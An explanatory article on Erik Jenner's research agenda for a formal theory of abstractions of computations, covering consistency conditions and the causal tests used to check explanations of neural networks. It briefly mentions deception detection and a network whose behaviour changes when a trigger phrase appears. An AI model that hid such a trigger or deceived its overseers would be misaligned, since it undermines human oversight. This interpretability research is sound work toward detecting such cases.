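# Erik Jenner's research agenda on abstractions of computations

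## What the agenda asked and why

An abstraction of a computation is a simplified account of how it works, which keeps some information about the process and discards the rest. Pseudocode, for example, gives the steps of a program without the details of any programming language. In *Research agenda* (2023), a post of 2 February on the forum LessWrong, Erik Jenner proposed to build a formal theory of such abstractions. Jenner was then a doctoral student in AI safety at UC Berkeley and is now a research scientist at Google DeepMind. The theory was meant to cover computations in general, but the target was neural networks, the systems behind modern AI.

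### The problem

A neural network is in effect a very long formula. Its constants, the weights, are set by training rather than by a programmer, and people cannot tell from them what the network is doing. Jenner gave two reasons: weights are a format that people find hard to think in, and there are far too many of them. Changing the format solves only the first problem. A neural network is mathematically equivalent to a decision tree, which is one of the most readable formats, but the tree for a capable network would be too large for anyone to follow.

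Anyone who reasons about a neural network has to leave out detail, as programmers routinely do with software. A newcomer to the Linux kernel starts by learning what the modules are and how they interact, rather than by reading the source code from top to bottom. A neural network has no designer who can say what its modules are, and it is difficult to determine which of the many possible simplified descriptions are correct.

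Researchers often start by drawing the network as a computational graph, in which each node computes its value from the nodes whose arrows point to it. They can choose how much of the network each node covers. In GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, a node might be a single neuron or a whole attention head. The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and these heads move information from one position in the text to another.

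The graph records how an answer is computed, and two programs can compute the same answer in different ways. For example, one program might add up the whole numbers from 1 to n by looping through them and keeping a running total, while another computes n(n+1)/2. They are different algorithms, even though they give the same output for every n.

An abstraction can drop detail about a computation's output, for instance by keeping only the five leading digits, or about its implementation, such as which sorting method a program uses. Jenner pointed out that dropping detail about the output also requires dropping detail about the implementation, because anyone who knows the exact implementation can work out the exact output.

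### Two goals, three examples

The agenda aimed to characterise all the abstractions of a given computation and to determine which of them are useful for a given purpose, such as detecting deception by an AI system. The next step would then be an algorithm that finds good abstractions efficiently. Jenner thought a general algorithm was less likely than a partial success, in which theorists could at least specify the problem formally and then tackle the important cases with special-purpose methods or generic optimisation. If even that failed, the work might still lead to new techniques for people who study networks by hand.

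Jenner used the word "abstraction" for a wide range of examples. The most familiar is machine code, an abstraction of logic gates. A programmer who adds two registers can predict the result without knowing how the gates pass a carry from one bit to the next.

The next example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The paper traces most of this ability to a subcircuit, a part of the full graph, with 26 attention heads. Roughly, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. This description leaves out the rest of the model, so it doesn't explain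 how the model handles most other inputs.

Even in this careful work, it is hard to say what counts as a correct description. Wang and colleagues found "backup" heads that copy the name only when an experimenter disables the heads that normally do so. Whether the backups belong in a correct description depends on whether it has to cover the damaged network or only the intact one. The circuit did better than a simpler candidate but failed the hardest test that Wang and colleagues ran.

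The third example is a hypothetical network that plays chess by searching through possible moves. One could describe it as one submodule that proposes moves, another that judges positions, and a search procedure that combines them. This description conveys something true and interesting about the whole network, though it reveals almost nothing about which move the network will choose or how either submodule works inside.

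Jenner had already contrasted the last two kinds of simplification in *Subsets and quotients in interpretability* (2022). The GPT-2 circuit describes one part of the network exactly and leaves out the rest, like a chapter of a book, while the chess description covers the whole in less detail, like a summary. Jenner thought most interpretability research produced exact descriptions of parts, and guessed that these were easier to get by experiment. Jenner named only two clear lines of work on high-level summaries, both about dividing networks into modules, but acknowledged that the post might have missed others.

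### Where the idea came from

The agenda's mathematics began with *Good ontologies induce commutative diagrams* (October 2022), in which Jenner asked what a ball-catching robot should keep track of. A robot that records only whether it has caught the ball cannot predict whether it will catch the ball a second from now, but one that records the ball's position and velocity in three dimensions can predict the future values of everything it records (ignoring the effects of air). In general, an abstraction is good if letting the world run for a moment and then simplifying gives the same result as simplifying first and then running the simplified model. Mathematicians then say that the diagram of the two routes commutes, and this became the agenda's consistency condition.

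A model that tracks nothing passes the test, because it makes no wrong predictions about the things it tracks. The agenda therefore needed its second goal. The robot cannot use its model to plan unless the model at least includes whether the ball has been caught.

Jenner's other example shows that which details are safe to discard depends on how the rest will be used. Computers store real numbers by their leading digits and an exponent. If people only ever added numbers, it would be almost as reasonable to store the 1,000th to 1,010th digits after the decimal point, because carries from further down rarely change them much. This doesn't work for multiplication, because the 1,000th digit of a product depends on digits throughout both factors.

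A second post, *Abstractions as morphisms between (co)algebras*, followed in January 2023. It addressed a problem left open in the addition example. Addition turns a pair of numbers into a single number, so the simplifying step before it cannot be the same function as the simplifying step after it. Category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies structure-preserving maps, supplies a rule for deriving one from the other. The same rule yields sensible notions of abstraction for random processes, agents that choose actions, and image classifiers. Jenner acknowledged that the underlying idea was "very, very far from new". Computer scientists had long compared systems by whether one can mirror the other's steps, and a reader replied to the October post with their own 1991 paper, which contained the same diagram.

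The plan to turn this old diagram into a general account of what trained networks compute was less common. Jenner had spent only about two months on it, plus two more on related topics, and warned readers that the post contained no theorems or experiments. For the time being, he would judge a proposed definition by whether it included the abstractions people already recognise as good and excluded nonsense. A later experiment might use Tracr, a tool that compiles a human-written program into a transformer, the type of network behind language models. The experimenter would then know the right abstraction beforehand and could test whether an automatic method recovers it.

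### How it differed from interpretability as practised

Mechanistic interpretability tries to describe the algorithm a trained network uses by studying its internal parts. Jenner wrote in the post that his agenda was "kind of" mechanistic interpretability, but there were differences, which the work on GPT-2 small helps to show. Wang and colleagues started at the model's output and worked backwards. At each step they replaced the signal from one head with the signal it gives on a sentence with other names, measured how far the model's preference for the right name fell, and then examined the heads that mattered. This experimental method took a great deal of skilled labour and studied one behaviour of one model in depth.

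Jenner wanted a more theoretical approach, and a broad survey of the kinds of abstraction that exist before anyone studied one kind in depth. This was a bet, since Jenner listed as a key uncertainty whether any useful abstractions existed beyond subcircuits and modules. The agenda also covered computations other than neural networks, such as circuits and Turing machines, for two reasons. A definition that has to work for all of them can be tested on more examples. Future AI systems might also consist of several networks joined by ordinary code, or of a single network that such code runs repeatedly, as the search procedure in the game-playing program AlphaZero already did.

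The agenda also aimed to automate all of interpretability from the top down, while other efforts automated larger and larger pieces of the manual work. It did not require people to understand the resulting abstractions. Software verification already uses abstractions that no person reads. Mechanistic anomaly detection might too, since it flags outputs that a model produced for unusual internal reasons and does not need a person to explain the usual ones.

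The piece-by-piece approach has since advanced considerably. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent a known circuit and the standard experimental tools, and asked it to explain what each component does. The agent was built on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model that newer ones have surpassed. On six circuits that human researchers had already analysed, its explanations were competitive with the published ones, but they were hard to grade. Published work had labelled one attention head in Pythia-160M, a small model, a "previous-token head". When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary text samples, the previous token drew the most attention in only 42% of cases, so the agent may have been right to disagree with the experts. There was also evidence that the underlying model had memorised at least one of the published analyses.

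Explanations are now easy to produce, but researchers still disagree about what counts as a correct one, so the agenda's question remains relevant. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that existing definitions of interpretability provide no formal principles for deriving concrete rules, and they propose basing a definition on four symmetries. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take a more philosophical approach in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, arguing that explanations should be causal and falsifiable.

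### Why describe the inside at all

People ultimately want good behaviour from an AI system, so it is fair to ask why they should care about its internal structure. Jenner posed this objection with a thought experiment about a short Python program guaranteed to closely match a neural network's outputs. The program would be enormously useful even if it used an entirely different algorithm. On this view, a faithful picture of the network's mechanism has no value of its own, and the case for it has to be practical.

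Jenner's practical case rests on the hypothesis that, for complicated computations, copying the internal structure is the most tractable way to approximate behaviour accurately across many inputs. The obvious alternative is to train a simpler model to reproduce the original's outputs. Jenner conceded that this is good enough on a narrow range of inputs, but nothing guarantees that the two models will generalise alike outside that range. For example, if a network behaves normally until a certain phrase appears, an imitator that never saw the phrase in training will match the network on tests that lack the phrase but miss the change in behaviour that the phrase triggers.

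This argument is reasonable, but it isn't enough to support the agenda. An abstraction will also miss the phrase's effect if it discards the part of the network that reacts to the phrase. Structure helps only if we can check that the discarded parts do not matter. The hypothesis is also about relative efficiency, and Jenner compared structural methods only with an imitator trained on narrow data, not with one trained on a very broad range of inputs. He is open about how limited his support is, saying only that the hypothesis "seems intuitively plausible" and "seems true in some examples".

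A related conjecture, if true, would support the hypothesis. Suppose two circuits give the same output on every input, and there is a short proof of this. Jenner conjectured that the proof must essentially work by showing that the circuits are structurally very similar at some low level of abstraction. In a weaker version, only some proof of about the same length has to work that way. Jenner thought that stating the conjecture formally might be most of the work, and would not have been surprised if any reasonable formal version turned out false, though it might still hold for most circuits met in practice.

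The two adding programs show why the conjecture's wording matters. If the loop is cut off at some maximum n, it becomes a circuit. A few lines of induction prove that it agrees with n(n+1)/2, yet the two seem to have no structure in common. Either this is a counterexample, or the fact used in the induction (after k steps, the running total is k(k+1)/2) counts as a shared abstraction. If it counts, the example doesn't refute the conjecture, but "structurally similar" then has quite a loose meaning.

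The closest experimental evidence comes from Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 very small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They found that the models attend far more to larger numbers and then copy what they attend to, and they used this to prove lower bounds on accuracy. The models' true accuracy averaged 99.9%.

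| Type of proof | Knowledge of the mechanism | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | None: run every possible input | about 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Cubic | Some: the model splits into three pathways, and order hardly matters | about 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | The full interpretation | about 2^21 | 70.2% |

A little knowledge of the mechanism cut the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million and lowered the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. This supports the idea that using a network's structure is the practical way to get guarantees over all inputs. But the evidence comes from one-layer models on a toy task, and the baseline is exhaustive checking, not the trained imitator. It also doesn't directly test the conjecture, because the proofs compare a network with a specification rather than with a second circuit.

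When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention step separately, they had to assume that the small errors combined in the worst possible way. This made the error bound orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee was worthless. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why such errors don't accumulate. If so, an approximate copy of a large network's structure may be quite accurate even if no one can prove it.

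### Failure modes named in advance

Jenner considered the philosophical difficulty of the problem one of the agenda's biggest potential weaknesses. Jenner tentatively replied that a cursory search had found surprisingly little work on this exact question, so perhaps nobody knew how hard it was, and that equally vague notions, such as information and causality, had been formalized mathematically before. Jenner also found it reasonable to object that this area of AI safety was already somewhat crowded and that a completely different agenda might be more valuable.

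When asked which criticisms were most worrying, Jenner put first the possibility of having missed something completely. Another worry was that the subject is too general, so there may be no tidy theory of abstraction to discover and little worth saying about computations as a class. The third was that even a correct framework might not change what interpretability researchers do, or might define good abstractions that no algorithm can find efficiently in the cases that matter.

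## A formal definition of abstraction, and where it falls short

*Research agenda* uses a simple definition of computation, meant to cover neural networks, ordinary programs and theoretical machines. A computation has a set M of memory states, a step function f that takes each state to the next, and a stopping test. It also has a function that turns an input into the first memory state and a function that reads an output off the last one. Running the computation means applying f repeatedly, starting from the first state, until the stopping test succeeds. Jenner assumed that every run eventually stops.

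A memory state must include everything that affects the rest of the run. For a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, this means both the tape and the machine's internal state. For a computational graph, Jenner ordered the nodes so that each comes after its inputs. A memory state gives every node either a value or the label "undefined", and each step fills in the value of one more node.

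An abstraction is a map A from M to a set of abstract states, and it usually sends many memory states to the same abstract state. On its own this would allow any grouping, however arbitrary. The consistency condition links the grouping to the computation. It requires an abstract step f′ such that, for every memory state m,

A(f(m)) = f′(A(m)).

This is the test from the ball-catching example, written in symbols. The order of stepping and simplifying must not change the result. Such an f′ exists exactly when any two states that A merges still share an abstract state one step later.

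### A counter with eight states

For example, a counter that runs from 0 to 7 and then starts again has f(m) = (m + 1) mod 8. If A records only whether m is even or odd, then A is consistent, because each step changes an even number to an odd one or vice versa, so f′ swaps the two.

Now let A record the answer to "is m at least 4?" The states 0 and 3 both give "no", but one step later they become 1 and 4, which give different answers. No f′ can map "no" to both answers, so this A is inconsistent. In binary, the counter has three digits. Parity is the last digit, which flips at every step. The answer to "is m at least 4?" is the first digit, which changes only when there is a carry from the other two, and A discards those.

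Only four of the 4,140 ways to group the counter's eight states are consistent. These group the states by their remainder after division by 1, 2, 4 or 8. There are so few because if a consistent A merges two states that are k apart, it has to merge every pair that is k apart. Listing all the abstractions of a computation was one of the agenda's goals, and we can do it for this counter. Jenner noted that even for a circuit of on-off nodes, the full set is not obvious.

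Two of the four abstractions are useless. Division by 8 leaves every state separate, so the abstraction is just the counter itself. Division by 1 puts all the states together and keeps no information. Abstractions of these two kinds satisfy the definition for every computation. Jenner therefore added that an abstraction should be minimal under some measure of size or complexity, and that it should help predict some aspect of the output that we care about. Jenner thought these two requirements might be enough, but acknowledged that their vagueness hid much of the difficulty.

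### The smallest consistent abstraction

Jenner made "minimal" precise using an ordering from *Good ontologies induce commutative diagrams*. One abstraction is at least as informative as another if the first abstract state determines the second. For example, the remainder of m after division by 4 determines its parity, but parity and "is m at least 4?" are not comparable because neither determines the other. Because such pairs exist, a computation could conceivably have several minimal abstractions. Jenner left this possibility open in both posts, then showed in a short follow-up that there is always exactly one.

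The proof discards the names of the abstract states. Two maps that differ only in their labels contain the same information, and Jenner had already largely accepted in *Abstractions as morphisms between (co)algebras* that one should treat them as the same abstraction. Without the names, A reduces to an equivalence relation ~, which records only which memory states A merges. *What Is a Macrostate?*, which a reader of the agenda recommended, uses the same correspondence between functions and partitions (divisions of a set into non-overlapping groups).

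For each relation ~, Jenner defined a relation ~(f) that contains the information about the next abstract state. It merges m₁ and m₂ if ~ merges f(m₁) and f(m₂). An abstraction is consistent if it already contains everything in ~(f). If it doesn't, the completion operator adds what is missing by merging two states only if ~ merges both the states and their successors. The consistent abstractions are exactly the fixed points of completion, meaning the ones it leaves unchanged.

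The Knaster–Tarski theorem then finishes the proof. It applies to order-preserving operators on a complete lattice, which is an ordered set in which every collection of elements has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. The equivalence relations on M form a complete lattice, and so do those that are at least as informative as some starting relation ~₀, which stands for whatever we care about. Completion preserves the ordering because an abstraction that contains more information about the present state also contains more about the next. The fixed points of completion therefore form a complete lattice too, and their least element is the unique minimal consistent abstraction that includes ~₀.

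For a finite computation we can find it by starting with ~₀ and applying completion until nothing changes. On the counter, "is m at least 4?" develops as follows:

| Completions applied | Groups of merged states |
|---|---|
| 0 | {0, 1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6, 7} |
| 1 | {0, 1, 2}, {3}, {4, 5, 6}, {7} |
| 2 | {0, 1}, {2}, {3}, {4, 5}, {6}, {7} |
| 3 | every state on its own |

The smallest consistent abstraction that answers the question is the whole counter. *Research agenda* warned that the definition might often return the full computation, because it in effect puts infinite weight on consistency. Someone who only needs to predict the answer one step ahead could stop at the four groups in the second row, and the six in the third row are enough for two steps.

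Computer scientists had worked on the same problem for decades. In *A Linear Time Solution to the Single Function Coarsest Partition Problem*, Paige and colleagues (1985) start with a set, a partition of it and a function on it, and look for the coarsest partition that respects both the original partition and the function. This can be used to reduce a finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed list of states, to as few states as possible. Algorithms from 1971 and 1974 split groups repeatedly, as in the table, while Paige and colleagues build the answer directly, in time proportional to the number of states. *Tight Lower and Upper Bounds for the Complexity of Canonical Colour Refinement* (2015) contains a similar uniqueness theorem for a method that groups the nodes of a graph by comparing their neighbours.

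Finding the minimal abstraction takes little compute if one can list the states, but a neural network has too many to list. Even a graph with only 100 on-off nodes has about 10^30 combinations of node values.

### Why the theorem settles little

Jenner wrote out the long proof before noticing that the most important case is trivial. Usually we care only about the output, so A can take any memory state, run the rest of the computation, and keep the part of the output we want to predict. The abstract step f′ is then the identity, because taking one more step doesn't change the final output. No consistent abstraction that predicts this part of the output can contain less information, because A keeps nothing else.

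Suppose the counter runs for exactly four steps and we want to know whether the final number is at least 4. The memory state is now a pair (m, t), where t is the number of steps taken so far, and each step adds one to both. There are 4 − t steps left, so

A(m, t) = "is m + 4 − t mod 8 at least 4?"

A run that starts at 6 passes through (6, 0), (7, 1), (0, 2), (1, 3) and (2, 4). In each of these states (m + 4 − t) mod 8 is 2, so the abstract state is "no" throughout. The abstraction maps the 40 possible memory states to just two. Completion had to keep all eight states distinct because the question then applied at every step, whereas here it applies only at the end.

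This abstraction meets every demand so far, but it doesn't explain how the counter works, because all of the counting takes place inside A. For a neural network, it would amount to running the remaining layers and looking at the answer. Every computation has an abstraction of this kind, so finding one gives no information about the mechanism. Jenner's agenda lists it as a trivial "black box" example. He hoped that the right version of the two demands would favour abstractions that reflect internal structure, but minimality in the sense of the theorem favours ones that don't.

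As a remedy, the follow-up post proposed requiring A itself to be simple, meaning either short to describe or easy to compute. An example from the agenda shows what this could achieve. A circuit built as a tree of two-input AND gates outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1. If A is the AND of the values that later gates still need at any given moment, it stays the same throughout the run, so f′ is again the identity.

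This A always equals the final output, so on any run it merges the same states as the black box. But the same short description of A works for every such tree, however the gates are arranged. If the circuit contains a NOT gate, the value of A flips for some inputs when the run reaches that gate, and consistency fails. Passing the test therefore does reveal something about how the circuit works.

The example also shows that it matters whether simplicity means a short description or a small amount of computation. If k values are waiting, A needs k − 1 AND operations, which is exactly the work the circuit still has to do. A limit on description length would accept this A, while a limit on the amount of computation might reject it along with the black box. Jenner did not choose between the two. The choice became more important in later tests on neural networks, where a sufficiently complicated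 map can make a poor explanation pass.

### Leaky abstractions

A simple A will rarely be exactly consistent. Jenner expected practically every abstraction used on neural networks to be leaky, meaning it meets the condition only approximately. To measure how badly an abstraction leaks, we need to know how likely each input or memory state is, and we need a distance between abstract states so that small errors count for less than large ones. The abstract step would probably have to return probabilities for the possible next states instead of a single next state.

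An abstraction can be probabilistic without being leaky. *Good ontologies induce commutative diagrams* gives the example of drawing red, green and blue balls from an urn without putting them back. Suppose someone knows the original contents and the number of draws so far, and keeps a count of the blue balls drawn. The next count is uncertain, but seeing the whole urn would not improve the forecast. Tracking the number of blue balls drawn times the number of red balls drawn works less well, because the possible next values depend on the separate counts. If the product is 4 because four blue balls and one red have been drawn, another blue ball makes it 5 and another red ball makes it 8. If two of each have been drawn, another blue or red ball makes it 6.

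The counter shows how a small leak can grow over several steps. If all eight states are equally likely, one step leaves the answer to "is m at least 4?" unchanged in six cases out of eight. The natural abstract step therefore keeps the answer with probability 3/4, which is accurate for a single step. Applying it four times gives a 53% chance that the answer is the same as at the start. But four steps of the actual counter always change the answer, because adding 4 moves every number into the other half of the range.

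One reader of the agenda argued that abstractions are almost always leaky, so the theory should focus on the complications leaks cause rather than on exact consistency. The reader saw only a 20% chance that a safety result would be useful if it required exact consistency. Jenner agreed that leaks are that common but was unsure how much extra difficulty they would add. Some problems, such as finding consistent abstractions efficiently, already arise in the exact case, and work on them would still be useful if the insights carried over to the leaky case. Jenner had begun to look at the leaky case and was optimistic that most of the insights would carry over.

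The uniqueness theorem, at least, does not extend in any simple way to approximate consistency. Jenner acknowledged in the follow-up that the three requirements then become competing objectives. Someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a smaller abstraction, and the answer will depend on the purpose. The same reader had predicted that most problems would have several acceptable abstractions. Jenner also expected many reasonable abstractions, with the best one depending on its use, but still hoped for a single general framework.

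### When several steps match one

The consistency condition pairs each step of the computation with one abstract step. This is a poor fit for a universal Turing machine, which takes a description of another Turing machine and an input, and produces the output that machine would give. The simulated machine is a very natural abstraction of the universal machine's computation. In the usual designs, A is easy to define because one can read the simulated tape and internal state off the universal machine's own tape.

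But the universal machine needs many steps to look up and carry out a single simulated step. The simulated machine's state stays the same for most of those steps and then changes. The same abstract state therefore sometimes leads to itself and sometimes to the next one, so no f′ exists. A similar problem arises in circuits when several nodes form one module. Jenner's workaround there was to have the abstraction also store how far the run has progressed. Jenner found this inelegant and did not know whether a similar trick would work for universal machines.

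A reader suggested requiring only that, from any non-final state, the computation eventually reach a state whose abstraction is the correct next abstract state. Jenner thought this could be reasonable, but pointed out that A would still have to assign an abstract state to every state in between, which may be impossible for some computations. He preferred to let the abstraction also specify which moments count as abstract steps, and to apply A only at those moments.

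This would make "is m at least 4?" work as an abstraction. If every fourth tick of the counter counts as one abstract step, the answer flips at each step, and the abstraction is exactly consistent. But if every seventh tick counts, the counter appears to run backwards, since adding 7 is the same as subtracting 1 when the numbers wrap around at 8. Under both Jenner's proposal and the reader's, a backward counter would qualify as an abstraction of a forward one, so the choice of moments needs its own restriction.

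A universal machine could also convert the machine it is given into a different one with the same outputs, and then simulate that one. Jenner suspected that the original and converted machines would often still be similar at some higher level. If they were not, a definition that rejected the original machine as an abstraction would correctly reflect the unusual way the universal machine works.

### Encodings and overlapping groups

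Jenner was optimistic that moderate extensions to the framework could handle leaks and mismatched steps. He was less sure about encoding, the way a computation represents its information. The framework addresses the size of neural networks but not the other obstacle the agenda opens with, which is that people find weights hard to read. A partition of the memory states is the same whether its groups are named "even" and "odd" or have labels that nobody can interpret. Jenner suggested that encoding might be a separate problem to solve outside the framework.

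Requiring A to be simple makes this separation difficult. If the counter stores its number in binary, A can compute the parity from one digit. If it stores the same eight numbers in a scrambled code, A may need a table with eight entries, even though the partition is the same. Jenner also noticed that seemingly minor choices about memory can affect which abstractions are available. Suppose we want a black box that covers only some of a circuit's inputs. If the circuit erases inputs once it no longer needs them, a memory state may not show which input it came from, in which case A can't distinguish the runs we care about from the rest.

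A reader of the follow-up post questioned using partitions at all. In a partition, every memory state belongs to exactly one group. Abstract interpretation, an established technique for analysing programs, allows overlapping descriptions, so one state can have several abstract values of different precision. For the counter, we might allow the descriptions "below 4", "at least 4" and "anything". The number 6 fits the last two. If we know only that m is at least 4, the next number could be 5, 6, 7 or 0, and the only description that covers all of these is "anything", which is vague but true.

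Jenner replied that the set of all partitions also contains finer and coarser ones, so the disagreement might mostly be about what counts as a single abstraction. He said he might be missing some differences, since abstract interpretation was still on his reading list. Partitions still seemed right to him for throwing away low-level details.

This answers only part of the objection. Choosing from the set of partitions fixes the level of detail before the run begins, whereas overlapping descriptions can become less precise during the run. This lets them handle leaks without probabilities, by giving a less precise but correct answer where a leaky partition would sometimes give a wrong one. But the answers may soon become too imprecise to use, as they do for the counter after one step.

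In the reader's thread, Jenner was also pointed to counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), a method that keeps partitions but does not require full consistency. It makes a partition progressively more detailed to prove a particular property of a program. The property determines how much detail is enough, so the process can stop well before separating every state.

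## Tests of whether an explanation of a network is correct

Jenner's definition covers any computation, but interpretability researchers usually face a narrower problem. They have a network, drawn as a graph L, and want to know whether a proposed explanation of it is correct on some range of inputs. The explanation consists of a simpler graph H and a mapping from each node of H to the corresponding node of L. By 2023, three lines of work had produced similar methods for checking such explanations, mostly independently. In *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023) put these methods into one notation and showed that each accepts some explanations that another rejects.

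### Graphs as causal models

A deterministic causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from its direct causes. If there are no loops, one can compute the values in order, starting with the variables that have no causes. A computational graph is the same thing, with nodes as the variables and each node's inputs as its direct causes. An intervention fixes a variable at a chosen value and recomputes the variables that depend on it. Interpretability researchers do this when they overwrite part of a network. The theory of when one causal model simplifies another originated separately from work on neural networks, but it applies to them directly.

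Let i be an intervention on L, including the choice of input. The map A translates the values of nodes in L into values of their counterparts in H, so it also translates i into an intervention A(i) on H. H is a causal abstraction of L if, for every i,

A(run(L, i)) = run(H, A(i)),

where "run" gives the values of all the nodes. In words, intervening on the detailed network and then simplifying the result must match simplifying the intervention and then running the simple model. This is the consistency condition with a whole run in place of a single step.

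A must leave the values of output nodes unchanged. Otherwise it could map every output to the same value, and there would be nothing for H to explain. If i changes a node that H omits, A(i) leaves out that change, so an omitted node must have no effect on anything H describes.

Checking all this directly would require writing down A for every node and trying every intervention. Each of the three practical tests checks something weaker.

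### Swapping values between inputs

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) illustrates its method with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose H first computes x + y and then adds z. To test whether some location in the network holds x + y, an experimenter runs the network on (1, 2, 3) but replaces the value at that location with the one it takes on (4, 5, 6). If H is right, the output is 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The experimenter doesn't need to know how the network encodes 9, because the run on (4, 5, 6) supplies the encoding.

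In the general version of an interchange intervention, the experimenter picks some nodes, runs both L and H on a base input with those nodes fixed at their values on other inputs, and compares only the final outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these interventions in which the outputs agree. Each intervention takes time proportional to the size of the graphs, but the number of possible sets of nodes grows exponentially with the number of nodes, so experimenters test a sample.

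The measure comes from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, who show with a tiny network that correct behaviour does not guarantee the expected mechanism. The network computes "x₁ and x₂" from two hidden units,

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂ and h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂,

and outputs "true" if their sum exceeds 1. It is right on all four inputs. According to H, h₁ stands for x₁ and h₂ for x₂. Now run the network on (0, 1) but take h₁ from (1, 0). H predicts "true", but the network gets 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95 and outputs "false". Each unit contains a little of the other input, and the network relies on it. Six of the 32 possible swaps fail, so the accuracy is 81.25%. One training step on a failed swap raised it to 100% without changing the network's ordinary behaviour.

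100% accuracy over all pairs of inputs guarantees causal abstraction if H has a single intermediate node, but not if H has several, because the test does not measure their values.

Early versions of the method also swapped only one node at a time, and Jenner and colleagues constructed an example where this misses errors. L has five identical nodes that each check whether x lies between 5 and 10, and it outputs their majority vote. In H, two nodes check only that x is at least 5, two check only that x is at most 10, and one does the full check. H outputs "true" if at least four of the five are true. H is wrong about four of the five nodes, but no single swap reveals this, while swapping two nodes can reveal it. If the base input is 7 and both "at least 5" nodes take their values from the input 1, L and H each have three true nodes, so L outputs "true" and H outputs "false".

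### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* starts from the idea that an explanation of a network determines which of the network's internal values can be replaced without affecting its behaviour. The test swaps values only in the network, L, and uses the explanation, H, to determine which swaps are allowed. A node in L may take its value from another input if the corresponding node of H has the same value on both inputs. A node that H omits may take its value from any input. If the explanation is correct, these swaps should preserve the network's output.

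The five-node example fails this test. Suppose the inputs are 1, 7 and 18, each equally likely, so the network outputs "true" a third of the time. On the base input 7, each of the two nodes labelled "at least 5" may take its value from 7 or 18. The real node is true on 7 and false on 18, so its value becomes a coin flip. The same happens to the two nodes labelled "at most 10", which may take their values from 1 or 7. The fifth node stays true, so the majority vote needs at least two of the four coin flips to come up true, which has probability 11/16. The base inputs 1 and 18 always give "false". The average after scrubbing is therefore 1/3 × 11/16 = 11/48, or about 0.23, instead of 1/3.

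The test compares averages because the behaviour to be explained is itself an average over a range of inputs, as the appendix to *Causal scrubbing* explains. Errors in opposite directions can cancel, so the test is in this respect more lenient than the others, which compare results input by input.

Before swapping anything, the method copies shared nodes until the graph is a tree. Suppose a graph has three paths from node a to the output d: a → b → d, a → c → d, and a → b → c → d. In the original graph, d can depend on at most two different inputs at once, one through b and one through c. The tree has a separate copy of b for each path that uses it, so all three paths can start from different inputs.

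Because of these copies, the time to compute a single scrubbed output can grow exponentially with the size of H. If a path splits in two and rejoins 20 times in a row, the tree contains more than a million paths.

Jenner and colleagues described the tree as the only way in which causal scrubbing is stricter than the other tests. A commenter replied that it makes the method more expressive rather than stricter. With separate copies, a researcher can propose that an attention head matters only to one particular head in the next layer. The two descriptions are compatible because the tree only adds combinations that might fail when H treats all copies of a node alike, but it also allows explanations that treat the copies differently. Jenner mostly agreed with the comment, though he worried that if researchers may rewrite the graph however they like, their hypotheses would no longer be precise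 claims about the original computation.

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues, 2023) tested causal scrubbing on synthetic graphs, where the right answer is known. The method identified the true hypotheses and measured how wrong others were, but the tests also revealed limitations.

### Locally consistent abstractions

Jenner's own definition, restricted to graphs, gives the third test. It takes one node of H at a time. Let g be the rule by which H computes this node from its parents, f the rule of the corresponding node in L, and p the values of that node's parents in L. The condition is

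A(f(p)) = g(A(p)).

The experimenter sets the values of a node's parents, taking them either all from one input or each from a separate input, and checks only that node, not anything further downstream.

This comparison requires explicit maps A. Usually nobody specifies these in advance, so the experimenter trains them and accepts H if any maps work, provided they leave the outputs unchanged. The check takes time proportional to the size of the graphs, plus the time to train the maps. In the worst case, training them is practically impossible. This happens if a node of L applies a one-way function to the input, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and the corresponding node of H stores the input itself, because A would have to reverse the function.

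If the condition holds exactly for all possible values, it also holds for whole runs, and H is a causal abstraction. The local test gives different results only when the experimenter uses a limited range of inputs or tolerates small errors, both of which are almost unavoidable with real networks.

### Where the tests disagree

Every causal abstraction passes the local test and gets full interchange intervention accuracy. Jenner and colleagues thought that there were probably no other implications between the methods, though they had not written out a counterexample for every pair. Four of their cases show how the verdicts differ:

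| Explanation | Interchange accuracy | Causal scrubbing | Local consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented circuits before a constant output | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| One of two duplicate circuits left out | rejects | rejects | often accepts |
| Every node merely keeps the whole input | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| 32-bit version of a 64-bit double pendulum | large error | large error | small error |

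If the network L and the explanation H both output the same constant, no swap can change either output, so a test that compares only outputs will accept H whatever circuit it contains. The local test also compares intermediate values, so it rejects H unless some map A can recover H's claimed values from the network. A preference for simpler explanations might also rule out invented circuits, but Jenner and colleagues did not know whether it would rule out all of them.

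For the duplicate circuits, suppose that L computes the same quantity twice and averages the copies, while H includes only one. On an ordinary input both copies might equal 10, so the average is 10 and H passes the local test. A swap can set the omitted copy to 4, which lowers the average to 7 while H still predicts 10. The swap test is not obviously better, because the second copy never changes the answer on a real input. Jenner admitted being confused about what "important for the output" should mean if only real inputs matter.

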